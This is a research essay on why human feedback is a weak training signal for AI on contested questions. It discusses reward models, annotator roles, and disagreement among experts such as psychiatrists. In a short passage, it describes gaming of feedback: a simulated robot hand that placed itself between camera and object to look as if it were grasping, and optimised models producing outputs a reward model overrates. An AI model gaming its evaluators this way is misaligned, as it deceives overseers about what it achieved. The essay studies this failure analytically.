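# Limits of human feedback as supervision for AI in contested domains

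## What human feedback is and when a question is contested

In machine learning, human feedback means the judgements people supply to shape how a model behaves: answers they write for it to copy, their choices between its answers, and their edits to its text. Developers of large language models rely on it because a model first trained to predict the next word across a huge body of text continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference with a prompt about who was president of the United States in 2006. A large model that had completed only this first stage of training gave the name, then continued with an executive order, a gambling law and a note about the calendar. An assistant model with further training gave only the name and the dates of the two terms.

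People can easily recognise the better of those two replies, even though it is hard to write down a rule that separates them, and the method relies on this difference. The people who make these judgements are called annotators, and the annotator pool is everyone whose judgements go into one dataset.

A question is contested when competent people disagree about the answer and no accepted test settles it. Annotators can still rank answers to such a question, and a developer can still train a model on the rankings, but what the model learns from them is much less clear than when the better answer is easy to recognise.

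### Demonstrations, rankings and corrections

A demonstration is an answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. It gives the model a conclusion, the steps towards it, a tone, and what the writer thought worth mentioning. Demonstrations are slow to produce and limited to what their writers are able to write.

A ranking is a judgement that one answer is better than another. Most people can compare two essays faster than they can write a good one, so rankings cost less and developers can collect more of them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), annotators ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. Some projects ask for ratings instead, such as one to five, but Lambert describes training on rankings as the common practice. Even when annotators mark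 how strongly they prefer an answer, developers have often kept only the choice of answer.

Recording only which of two answers annotators prefer loses information about how much better it is. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that applies directly to written answers. Suppose a plain type of answer is always worth 1, and everyone recognizes this. A subtler type is worth 10, but annotators see its merit in only 40% of cases and score it at 0 in the rest. The plain type wins six comparisons in ten, although the subtler one is worth at least four times as much on average.

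A correction is a person's edit or criticism of a model's answer. Developers can train on an edit by treating the edited version as preferred over the original. Unlike a ranking alone, a correction shows where the answer went wrong. But annotators can only correct faults they notice, and Casper and colleagues note that corrections take a lot of effort and depend on the annotator's skill.

### From judgements to a trained model

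The usual three-step training sequence follows that of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements used to train it.

The first stage is imitation. The contractors wrote demonstrations that went into a training set of about 13,000 prompts. The model learned to predict the demonstrations word by word, as it had earlier learned to predict web pages.

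Next comes a reward model, a second model that learns from the rankings to give any answer a score, so that answers the annotators would prefer score higher. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on some 33,000 prompts. To turn rankings into scores a developer needs an assumption about how people choose, and the standard one comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each answer has a hidden score. The chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their two scores:

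P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

With equal scores the chance is 50%. A gap of 2 in favour of A raises it to about 88%.

Now suppose ten experts compare two answers, A and B, to Newcomb's problem, a disputed question in decision theory, the study of rational choice. In the problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Answer A is an argument for taking both boxes, and answer B is an argument for taking only the closed one. Seven experts prefer A, three prefer B, and nobody can check who is right.

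A reward model that matched this panel exactly would score A about 0.85 above B, the gap that corresponds to a 70% chance of A being chosen. (In practice, the scores are fitted to many thousands of comparisons, so no single pair matches perfectly.) Only the gap matters, because adding a hundred to both scores would leave the predicted choice unchanged. The rankings therefore don't show whether A is a good answer or just less bad than B. Lambert points out that in practice the winning answer is often incorrect, and that sometimes every answer on offer is wrong.

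The standard model also assumes that all annotators share one underlying way of choosing, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method for statisticians. Ten experts who each choose A seven times in ten would produce the same gap between the fitted scores for A and B as a panel in which seven are sure of A and three are sure of B. In the first panel the votes for B are noise, but in the second the three experts who chose B may have an argument that the other seven have not answered. The usual practice is to treat every difference between annotators as noise.

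The last step is optimisation. The language model generates answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts for this step, none with human labels, so the reward model entirely replaced the annotators.

The reward model is only dependable on answers that resemble those the annotators compared, and unrestrained optimisation leads the language model to strange answers that the reward model scores too highly. Casper and colleagues report that, without some restraint, language models often end up producing nonsense. Developers therefore keep a copy of the model from before optimisation, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the trained model's probabilities for its answers move away from the copy's. The stronger the penalty, the closer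 the model stays to its starting point and the less it can raise its score. The penalty's strength also affects how much of the seven-to-three split survives training.

The penalty guards against the reward model's mistakes on unfamiliar answers. It adds no information about whether the annotators were right on familiar ones.

Training recipes have become much more elaborate since 2022. Leading models now go through many rounds of training, AI systems make some of the comparisons that people used to make, and some methods train on the comparisons directly without a separate reward model. The best known of these methods, direct preference optimisation, keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. Replacing human judges with AI ones changes whose judgement the scores approximate, and Liu and colleagues warn that the AI judge's biases can distort the result. According to Lambert, outsiders do not know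 what mix of human and AI comparisons today's leading models use. Lambert also found no open model whose developers had released both their full human preference data and the method they used to collect it.

### Four kinds of question

How much any of this matters depends on the question that annotators are judging.

For some questions, a program can check the answer by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against tests. Developers can then reward the model whenever the check passes, without human judges. This method, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, has driven much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and coding. Liu and colleagues stress that it applies only where someone can verify outputs objectively, and that even there the check usually covers a narrow part of what makes an answer good.

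Other questions have answers that an expert can check. For example, careful reading can establish whether a summary contains a claim that the original text lacks. Human feedback helps with such questions. On tasks where the answer should draw only on the supplied text, InstructGPT, which was trained with human feedback, made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Annotators still miss many errors. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people judging summaries overlooked more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. But counting missed errors requires a better check than the one that missed them, and a developer who has a better check can use it to find bad annotators or train good ones.

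Other questions are contested because experts disagree about the facts or the reasoning. Newcomb's problem is an example. Running the game a thousand times would not settle it, because both camps already agree that people who take one box would leave richer. Those who favour two boxes reply that the money was in place or absent before anyone chose, so taking the extra thousand was the rational choice in every round. Both sides want the money, so a difference in values does not explain the split. They disagree about what counts as a good reason to act.

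Finally, people disagree about values. When someone asks for information that could do harm, one annotator may give more weight to helping the person and another to preventing the harm. Ouyang and colleagues had their annotators put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Liu and colleagues ask what training should estimate for such questions, since the target could be an average preference, a preference for each group, or a preference for each person.

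The difference between a dispute over reasoning and a dispute over values bears directly on what a vote is worth. If ten people must share one assistant and disagree about how blunt it should be, siding with seven of them is a defensible procedure, though the other three may resent it. If ten people disagree about whether an argument is valid, siding with the seven is a bet that the majority has it right. (Philosophers who think that moral questions have correct answers would say the same about many disputes over values. The line between the two is itself disputed.)

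Training data seldom records which kind of question an annotator was given. Of the prompts used for InstructGPT, about 57% were open-ended writing and brainstorming, and about 18% were classification and question answering. Annotators ranked answers to all of these prompts in the same way, and their rankings were used to train a single reward model.

### Disagreement and the missing adjudicator

Whether annotators disagree about a question is separate from whether anyone can adjudicate it, that is, settle which answer is correct by a method more reliable than the opinions in dispute. Split votes show only disagreement, so looking for them is not enough to find contested questions.

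A panel can disagree about a question that a quick test would settle. For example, seven out of ten programmers may expect a function to return the right value on an empty list, while three expect it to crash. Running the function shows which group is right, regardless of the vote.

A panel can also be unanimous and wrong. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that people trained to grasp an object by judging flat images of its attempts. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked the same in the images as reaching for it. This is a systematic error, which annotators share, so adding more of them does not average it out. In this case, a second camera showing another angle would have exposed it.

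Contested questions are hardest to recognize when annotators agree and there is no independent way to check the answer. Suppose the ten experts had all studied under the same two-boxer and all voted for A. The dataset would look cleaner than the seven-to-three one and the reward model would fit it more easily, but the question would be just as open as before. Reported agreement rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which its developers considered high for such a complex task. We can't tell from this figure alone how much of the disagreement came from carelessness, taste or real dispute, or how much of the agreement was shared error.

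Three claims about training on contested questions need testing, and they are independent enough that one could fail while the others stand.

Feedback passes on the blind spots of the pool of annotators, the kinds of mistake or insight they regularly fail to notice. A serious objection is that most of what a language model knows comes from its first stage of training, on text by far more people than any pool contains. On what Lambert calls the elicitation view, later training mostly draws out abilities the model already has. A ranking can bring forward an answer that no annotator could have written, but only if the annotators recognise it as better when they see it.

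Another problem is that training favours the majority view. Casper and colleagues state without qualification that the majority wins when preferences differ. This would be a problem even with a flawless pool of annotators, because it comes from how the procedure treats minority positions after feedback is collected. Whether it must happen, and how completely, depends on the method and its settings.

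The remaining claim is that approval does not certify an answer that nobody can adjudicate. To certify an answer is to give good grounds for relying on it beyond the fact that people like it. Ouyang and colleagues were careful to describe their model as aligned to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and themselves. They also tested whether other people shared those preferences. Reward models trained on four-fifths of the annotators predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they had learned from. A separate group of annotators who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. These results are good evidence that the model had not just learned the quirks of a few individuals. But the tests still measured approval, which was also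 the training signal, and Casper and colleagues observe that failures in training and evaluation then tend to coincide. If the seven experts are wrong about Newcomb's problem, a second panel from the same departments will probably approve of the same answer.

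## Deciding what the annotators' judgements are meant to show

A seven-to-three vote by experts for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem could mean three things to a developer. If the experts were applying the developer's own guidelines, the vote shows what the developer's staff would probably have chosen. If the developer wanted to know whether taking both boxes is rational, the vote is evidence, strong or weak, that it is. If the developer had promised to follow the panel, the vote is a decision. The dataset looks the same in all three cases, but the developer should choose the experts, question them and count their votes differently in each.

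In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) calls these roles extension, evidence and authority. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Coyne finds that published projects use all three, and that developers rarely say which one they intend.

### What each role requires

Annotators in the extension role stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every answer. The designers should pick people who reproduce their own judgements and drop those who diverge too much. A suitable instruction is "Which answer best fits company policy?" Designers can check the annotators' work against their own labels. They can also take the majority's choice, because the only target is the designers' own judgement and departures from it are noise. If they think the annotators got a case wrong, they are free to overrule them. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose developers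 screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the developers' own judgements, with a soft cutoff at 75%.

In the evidence role, annotators tell the designers something they don't already know. If it is a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, the annotators should have relevant knowledge, and the instruction should ask them to use it, as in "Given what you know, is this true?" Agreement between them suggests they are right, though they could also share an error. If the designers want to know what a community thinks, they need a representative sample, or people who know the community well. They should ask "Would most people find this offensive?" and keep the percentages, because they set out to measure how opinion splits. Testing these annotators against the designers' own labels would make no sense.

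The usual argument for trusting a majority on factual questions goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. If judges vote independently and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows. The same reasoning shows what seven votes to three are worth. Suppose that A and B seemed equally likely to be right before the vote, and that each expert independently picks the right answer with probability p. Three votes on each side cancel out, and the remaining four multiply the odds on A by

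(p / (1 − p))^4

If p is 0.6, the vote raises the chance that A is right from 50% to about 84%. If p is 0.5, the chance stays at 50%, and if p is 0.4, it falls to about 16%. A developer can estimate p for pharmacists by asking them about doses with known answers, but nobody can do the same for decision theorists on Newcomb's problem, because that would require knowing the answer.

Annotators with authority decide what the system should do. On this view, the developer has reason to comply because of who the annotators are, even if it thinks they are mistaken. A lone annotator has no such authority. Coyne argues that a group could acquire it, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer consents to be bound. The instruction should then state the decision explicitly as "Should the system be able to produce this?" Neither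 the designers' labels nor agreement among annotators is a suitable check on the group's decisions. How to count the votes is a question of fairness. Majority rule is the default, and it is easier to accept when people who lose one vote can win others. But a minority group may have a claim to extra weight.

Ten decision theorists, however good, would not have this sort of authority, because they don't represent anyone. Consent is also a weak point, because Coyne admits that developers seldom give it explicitly, and a vote that a developer can discard after seeing the result is effectively a poll.

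### When the roles get mixed

A representative sample of annotators can show what the public believes, but not whether the belief is correct. Suppose a developer asks a thousand adults, chosen to represent the public, whether an answer about a drug dose is right, and a common misconception leaves each of them with a 45% chance of judging it correctly. If they vote independently, the majority will be correct less than once in a thousand times. Ten pharmacists who also vote independently, and are each right 90% of the time, will produce a correct majority in more than 99% of cases.

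The opposite mistake is to give experts a decision that isn't theirs. One of Coyne's examples is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Who won is a fact that a historian can state, but Coyne still assigns the decision about whether to answer to the authority role, because it concerns how a widely used system should behave in a political dispute, and the public has a claim to be heard on that.

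Coyne describes three ways confusion about roles damages a project. One is self-defeat, where parts of the project work against each other. For example, a developer may recruit people to capture community standards and then remove those who disagree with the designers. In a milder case from 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, but also discussed hard cases with them in a shared channel. Coyne thinks this diluted the annotators' own judgement, though it may have been necessary in practice.

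Vague instructions cause what Coyne calls fragmentation. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One annotator could read this as a request to apply company policy, another to give their own opinion, and another to guess what the public thinks. Their rankings would then go into the same dataset as if they had all answered the same question. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. This is plausible, but Coyne has no experiment to support it and calls for studies of how instructions affect judgements.

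The last problem is that responsibility can be misattributed. A developer may tell the public that independent experts or citizens shaped its model but keep the power to overrule them. Responsibility for harm then seems to shift to the annotators, even though the developer has kept nearly all the control.

Some combinations make sense. People may have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because of how courts select them. Coyne thinks evidence and authority can combine in the same way. Extension and evidence can also fit together if the designers want the model to track the facts. They should then choose annotators who know the facts rather than ones who think like designers.

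Coyne mainly advises splitting judgements into parts and treating each part according to its role. "Helpfulness", for instance, covers both whether an answer is correct and how long it is. Splitting takes more computing and doesn't settle how much each part should count. Still, it helps with an answer to Newcomb's problem, because the developer can choose the tone and experts can check that the answer states the problem correctly. The conclusion is the difficult part, and what annotators can contribute there depends on whether a correct conclusion exists and whether people can recognise it.

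### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute address the problem of recognition using a spectrum from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, which runs from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, so it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

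Many fuzzy tasks are easy for people to judge. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of saying whether an image contains a bus, which nearly everyone can do even though hardly anyone could write a rule that covers every bus from every angle. They put writing in the same group, and think that human feedback on it is reliable enough to explain why models already write well. So the lack of a rule is not by itself a reason to distrust annotators.

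The trouble lies in a narrower class, which they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These lack clear criteria too, but people who judge them also make systematic mistakes. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. The field widely accepted it without good evidence. It took Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 to make physicists give it up. A panel of leading physicists in 1880 would have agreed with one another and rewarded the wrong answer. (The institute's researchers are mainly worried about undetected errors of this kind in AI safety research.)

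Not everyone uses these words in the same way. *Benchmarking real work*, a post about testing AI on software engineering, uses "fuzzy" to mean hard to evaluate, which would leave out the bus. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to treating "hard to verify" as a single category, and a reader's comment on that post separates out tasks that are merely expensive to check. That distinction matters for contested questions because a developer can pay for an expensive check on a sample of answers and find out how good the annotators are, but can't do so when no check exists.

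The institute's definition is also difficult to apply, because showing that human judgement is systematically flawed requires a better standard to compare it with. Later physics provided such a standard for judgements about the aether. We have none for Newcomb's problem, so we can say only that if it has a correct answer, either three or seven of our ten experts have missed it.

Developers can easily lose sight of this when they work on getting cleaner data. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored again. At first, a researcher's preferences matched those of colleagues outside the pair 53% of the time, which is close to chance. For judgements made after discussion and with strong confidence, the figure was 68%. Discussion and filtering had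 made the labels more consistent, but the labels still recorded which proposals researchers preferred, which Baig and colleagues acknowledge is a proxy. They don't establish whether the preferred projects would have produced better research.

### Is there a fact for annotators to miss?

When reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the matter, Coyne recommends treating annotators' judgements as extension or authority and rules out treating them as evidence. But in such cases there may be no correct answer, or there may be one that nobody knows how to check. If there is one, expert judgements could still be evidence about it, although we wouldn't know how strong.

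Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, takes seriously the possibility that some philosophical questions have no answer independent of us. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, describes much of philosophy as extending concepts from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. For example, people use the word "wrong" confidently in everyday life, but that practice may not determine a single answer to whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments. We might still care a great deal that an AI extends the concept in our way, just because it is ours. Teaching it to do so would be less like teaching mathematics and more like bringing it up in a culture.

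If this is right, human judgement is part of what makes an answer correct. Annotators can still be wrong, because Carlsmith's standard is the philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, and a choice made in five minutes may differ from what the same person would endorse after a year of thought. Different people might also endorse different philosophies on reflection, and Carlsmith takes no position on whose an AI should follow.

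The idea fits Newcomb's problem quite well. In most everyday choices, the act that causes the best result is also the act you would be gladdest to learn you had chosen, so we rarely have to decide which of these features makes a choice rational. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's involvement means that they belong to different acts, and perhaps our ordinary use of "rational" doesn't determine which feature to follow.

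The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, takes the opposite view of many philosophical questions. Whether God exists and which theory of time is correct are not facts about human attitudes. The post also treats Newcomb's problem as having a right answer that careful thought could find without any experiment. If so, the seven experts could be wrong, regardless of how anyone is inclined to extend the word "rational".

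Bentham's Bulldog adds that if some answers did depend on our attitudes, AI would find them more easily, because what we would care about in other circumstances is verifiable. This seems too quick, because nobody can put a person through ideal reflection and observe what they would then care about.

A comment under Carlsmith's essay objects that much of human philosophy must be wrong, given how much people disagree. That follows only if the people who disagree are answering the same question and it has one answer. If Carlsmith is right about a particular question, two camps could disagree about it forever without either making a mistake. So we can't tell from the amount of disagreement whether Carlsmith's view or the commenter's is correct, and that question is itself contested.

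A developer can keep accurate records without settling whether a contested question has a correct answer. Suppose seven of ten experts prefer answer A and three prefer B. If there is a correct answer, the three who chose B may have found it. If there isn't, the split reflects how trained people apply the concept to new cases. The record "seven of ten experts preferred A" is accurate either way, but nobody knows enough to justify the label "A is correct".

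### Sorting questions before collecting judgements

Four questions help to decide what annotators can contribute:

- What would settle the matter?
- Who could apply that test?
- When does the outcome arrive?
- Does the answer depend on what people value?

The last question resembles a distinction in *LLM verification* (2025) between properties whose truth depends on human judgement and properties whose truth depends on the world. It also helps to check the wording first, because an ambiguous or vague item can have more than one correct response, as *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) points out. One expert may take "Which answer is better?" to mean which is better argued, while another takes it to mean which is closer to the truth. Rewriting the question can remove that kind of disagreement.

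When a model offers a proof of a theorem about prime numbers, a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks every step of a formally written proof, can settle whether it is valid. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) gives this as a case where checking is much easier than producing. Anyone who can run the program gets the result at once, and nobody's values affect it. People still need to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, and to judge whether the proof is clear.

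Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that Germany's unemployment rate will be above 8% in two years. Public official figures will eventually show whether this happened, but too late for this round of training. One result also won't show whether 20% was a good estimate, because events with that probability should happen one time in five, so the developer needs many forecasts. In the meantime, the developer can use annotators' judgements as evidence and choose annotators by their forecasting record. Carlsmith notes that people can grade older or shorter-term forecasts while they wait, but that they never get this kind of feedback in ethics.

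In a harder case, a user tells an assistant that they want to die, and annotators compare two replies. Whether a reply lowers the risk of suicide is a factual question. Careful studies of many users might estimate the effect, slowly and within strict ethical limits, but the developer will seldom learn what happened to this person. Clinicians' judgements are evidence about the effect, though psychiatrists disagree measurably with one another. People who have been in that position can best judge whether the reply feels respectful. How far the assistant should press someone who refuses help depends partly on how we weigh autonomy against safety. One clinician's ranking of the replies would merge these three questions into a single preference.

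Some parts of an answer to Newcomb's problem are easy to check. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box win $990,000 on average, and people who take both win $11,000. An answer that gets these figures wrong deserves a low ranking. But no one has a test for which choice is rational, no future event will settle the question, and the experts' disagreement doesn't come from different values. Their votes on which choice is rational are at best evidence of unknown strength.

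Population ethics asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Annotators might be asked whether a world of ten billion excellent lives is better than a vastly larger one whose lives are barely worth living. Logic can show that some attractive principles contradict each other, and a program could check the proof, but no observation will show which principle to give up. Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog would disagree about whether the answer depends on what people value. A representative assembly could fairly decide whether a public assistant should take a side or explain the rival views, but its vote would not show which world is better. Even if human judgement helps make one answer right, the judgement that counts is the one people would reach after reflection, and an assembly can only report what its members think now.

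## Choosing annotators and reading their agreement

After deciding what the judgements should show, a developer has to choose who will make them. Seven of our ten experts preferred A, but a different ten might have split evenly or preferred B. Developers usually check a pool of annotators by giving several of them the same items and measuring how much they agree.

Measuring agreement between annotators is useful because if two of them give unrelated scores to the same answers, at least one is a poor guide to what the developer wants to know. But it is easy to read too much into high agreement, and low agreement can mean several things.

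### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement can be high by chance alone. If two annotators each mark 90% of answers as safe at random, without reading them, they will agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer measures of inter-rater reliability (how consistently different people judge the same items) that correct for chance agreement.

One of these is Krippendorff's alpha, which Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend when not every annotator sees every item:

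alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The chance level is the agreement we would expect after pooling all the labels and assigning them to the items at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the annotators agree no more than chance, and a negative value means they agree less than chance. If our two annotators did read the answers and agreed on 85% of them, alpha would be only about 0.17.

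Alpha can be close to zero even when every vote has a clear majority. Suppose ten experts split seven to three on each of a hundred questions, and A and B win equally often. Two experts picked at random will agree on 53% of the questions, and alpha will be about 0.07.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. One common version compares the variation between answers with all the variation in the scores:

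ICC = variation between answers / (variation between answers + variation in raters' strictness + leftover variation)

An ICC of 0.27 means that differences between the answers account for about 27% of the variation in ratings. Averaging the ratings of k raters cancels some of the remaining variation, which raises the reliability to k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC).

Low values can come from careless annotators, vague instructions or different standards. They can also come from answers that are too alike to tell apart, even if the raters' scores are close. One strict rater lowers both measures even when everyone ranks the answers in the same order, although this doesn't affect the data for a developer who trains on each person's rankings. High values show that the annotators respond to the same features of the answers in the same way, but not that those features are the right ones.

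### When experts disagree

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) measured agreement among experts in mental health, where a bad answer can lead to a death. They gave each of four language models the same 90 invented prompts about mental health problems and collected 360 responses. Three certified psychiatrists attended a 90-minute calibration session, then scored every response on eight five-point scales without knowing which model had written it. This produced 1,080 annotations of eight scores each.

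| Scale | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
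| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Jafari and colleagues use guidelines under which an ICC below 0.40 is poor, an ICC of at least 0.75 is excellent, and an alpha below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions. Every single-rater figure in the table falls well short of these standards.

Agreement was worst on boundaries, meaning how clearly a response set out the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while Rater A used 3, 4 and 5. This gap in strictness explains the negative alpha better than Jafari and colleagues' interpretation, which is that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. Their interpretation doesn't fit the slightly positive ICC on the same scale. Alpha's chance disagreement is calculated from everyone's pooled scores, so two raters who keep to different parts of the scale will disagree more than chance would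 predict.

Interviews afterwards explained the gap. C gave high marks only when a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, reasoning that nobody can know how isolated the user is or whom else they could consult. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More generally, A first considered whether each response could hurt someone, B worried that safe but cold replies would make a person close the chat and not try again, and C looked for awareness of the user's culture and stage of life. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent clinical philosophies, each defensible within psychiatry, and that an average of the three scores represents none of them.

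This is convincing for boundaries, where the scores and the interviews are consistent. The two harm scales are harder to interpret. C's averages on them were 4.73 and 4.78 out of 5, which leaves little room for responses to differ and so tends to lower the ICC. Jafari and colleagues take these scores to mean that C saw more danger than the others did. But they also describe 5 as the best score on every scale, which would mean that C saw less danger than the others.

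They report that experts disagreed most on suicide and self-harm. Scores deviated by an average of 0.598 of a point for responses that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, against 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest. The deviation was in fact slightly higher, at 0.602, for responses that might reinforce hallucinations. The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be chance, but it is only about a seventh of a point. It is more worrying that experts did not agree well on any topic, including those where errors are most dangerous.

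Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, can't represent their profession, and Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof that needs replication. Each psychiatrist scored each response once, so we don't know how consistently they would score the same response again. They also saw only one message and one reply, without any history or knowledge of what happened next. One psychiatrist said that raters had to imagine the person receiving the reply and might imagine different people. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from missing information rather than differences in philosophy.

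If other psychiatrists resembled these three, the averaging formula implies that a panel of 32 would raise the reliability of the average boundaries score to 0.75. A second panel of 32 would produce similar averages. But those averages would still blend A's standard with C's, and no one has argued that the blend is good for patients.

Clinicians can agree much better than this. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, some of whom were at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety. They were unanimous on about 75% of the 450 judgements, and alpha was 0.77.

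The difference is partly due to what the clinicians saw, since these conversations ran for up to 20 turns. The clinicians also all worked for Spring Health, whose staff led the study, and received feedback on their agreement after each batch of 30. But the rubric probably matters too. It breaks each aspect of safety into specific criteria, and under one of these a chatbot that never mentions being an AI is "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm. The question that divided A and C was therefore settled before any clinician started rating. In terms of Coyne's three roles, the clinicians extended the judgement of the people who wrote the rubric. An alpha of 0.77 is good evidence that they did this reliably, but not that the rubric is right about how much a missing reminder matters.

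### Whether a recorded preference is a preference

Reliability measures compare annotators with one another on the assumption that each had a view to record. Several studies give reasons to doubt that assumption.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers. The students scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose directly between the two, with "no preference" allowed. A student's direct choice matched the one implied by their own scores 60% of the time, while two students' direct choices matched 59% of the time. After correction for chance, students agreed with themselves somewhat more than with each other (0.50 against 0.40). The pairs that caused strong disagreement overlapped by only about a quarter between the two formats. A developer who uses split votes to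 find contested questions will therefore also find some that the format made difficult.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations do not reflect a stable preference. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one annotator scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model. That annotator may have had real but competing reactions, since a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

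Ghafouri and colleagues draw their main evidence about safety from a dataset described in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people recruited online rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. They identified three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points, and one person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls. In 71% of cases, the ratings were within 15 points, so most people were fairly consistent. Three pairs is also a small sample, and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

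Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, whereas random noise would leave the two averages about equal. They then repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. However, their appendix counts 17 changed prompts out of 150 (about 11%) when only the consistent half votes and 11 when only the inconsistent half does, and the 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts. Li and colleagues had also chosen mostly borderline prompts, where verdicts change easily.

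For this test, Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied in random sets of that person's ratings. This creates a further problem because the dataset deliberately contains both mild and severe prompts. Someone who carefully tells them apart may look inconsistent, while someone who condemns everything on a topic looks consistent. That could explain part of the 13-point gap. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

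A different experiment tested whether people notice when someone misreports their choice. Psychologists call the failure to notice "choice blindness" and first showed it with photographs of faces. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gave 50 online workers 20 pairs of AI answers each and asked them to pick the better one. On four of the 20 trials, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled it as their choice and asked them to justify it. Workers objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

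The result doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because the swap came after the choice and the page showed only one answer, so workers had nothing to compare it with. In 69 of the swapped trials, the worker's justification fitted the answer they had first picked. Another 71 justifications were too vague to match either answer, and only 42 drew on the substituted one. Across the experiment, 40% of workers showed some awareness of the swaps, including some who mentioned them only in a questionnaire at the end. Wu therefore gives better evidence against written justifications than against choices. A developer who asks annotators to explain their rankings may get explanations composed to fit whatever answer is on the screen. The psychiatrists' interviews also came after their ratings, though C's account of boundaries at least matches hundreds of scores.

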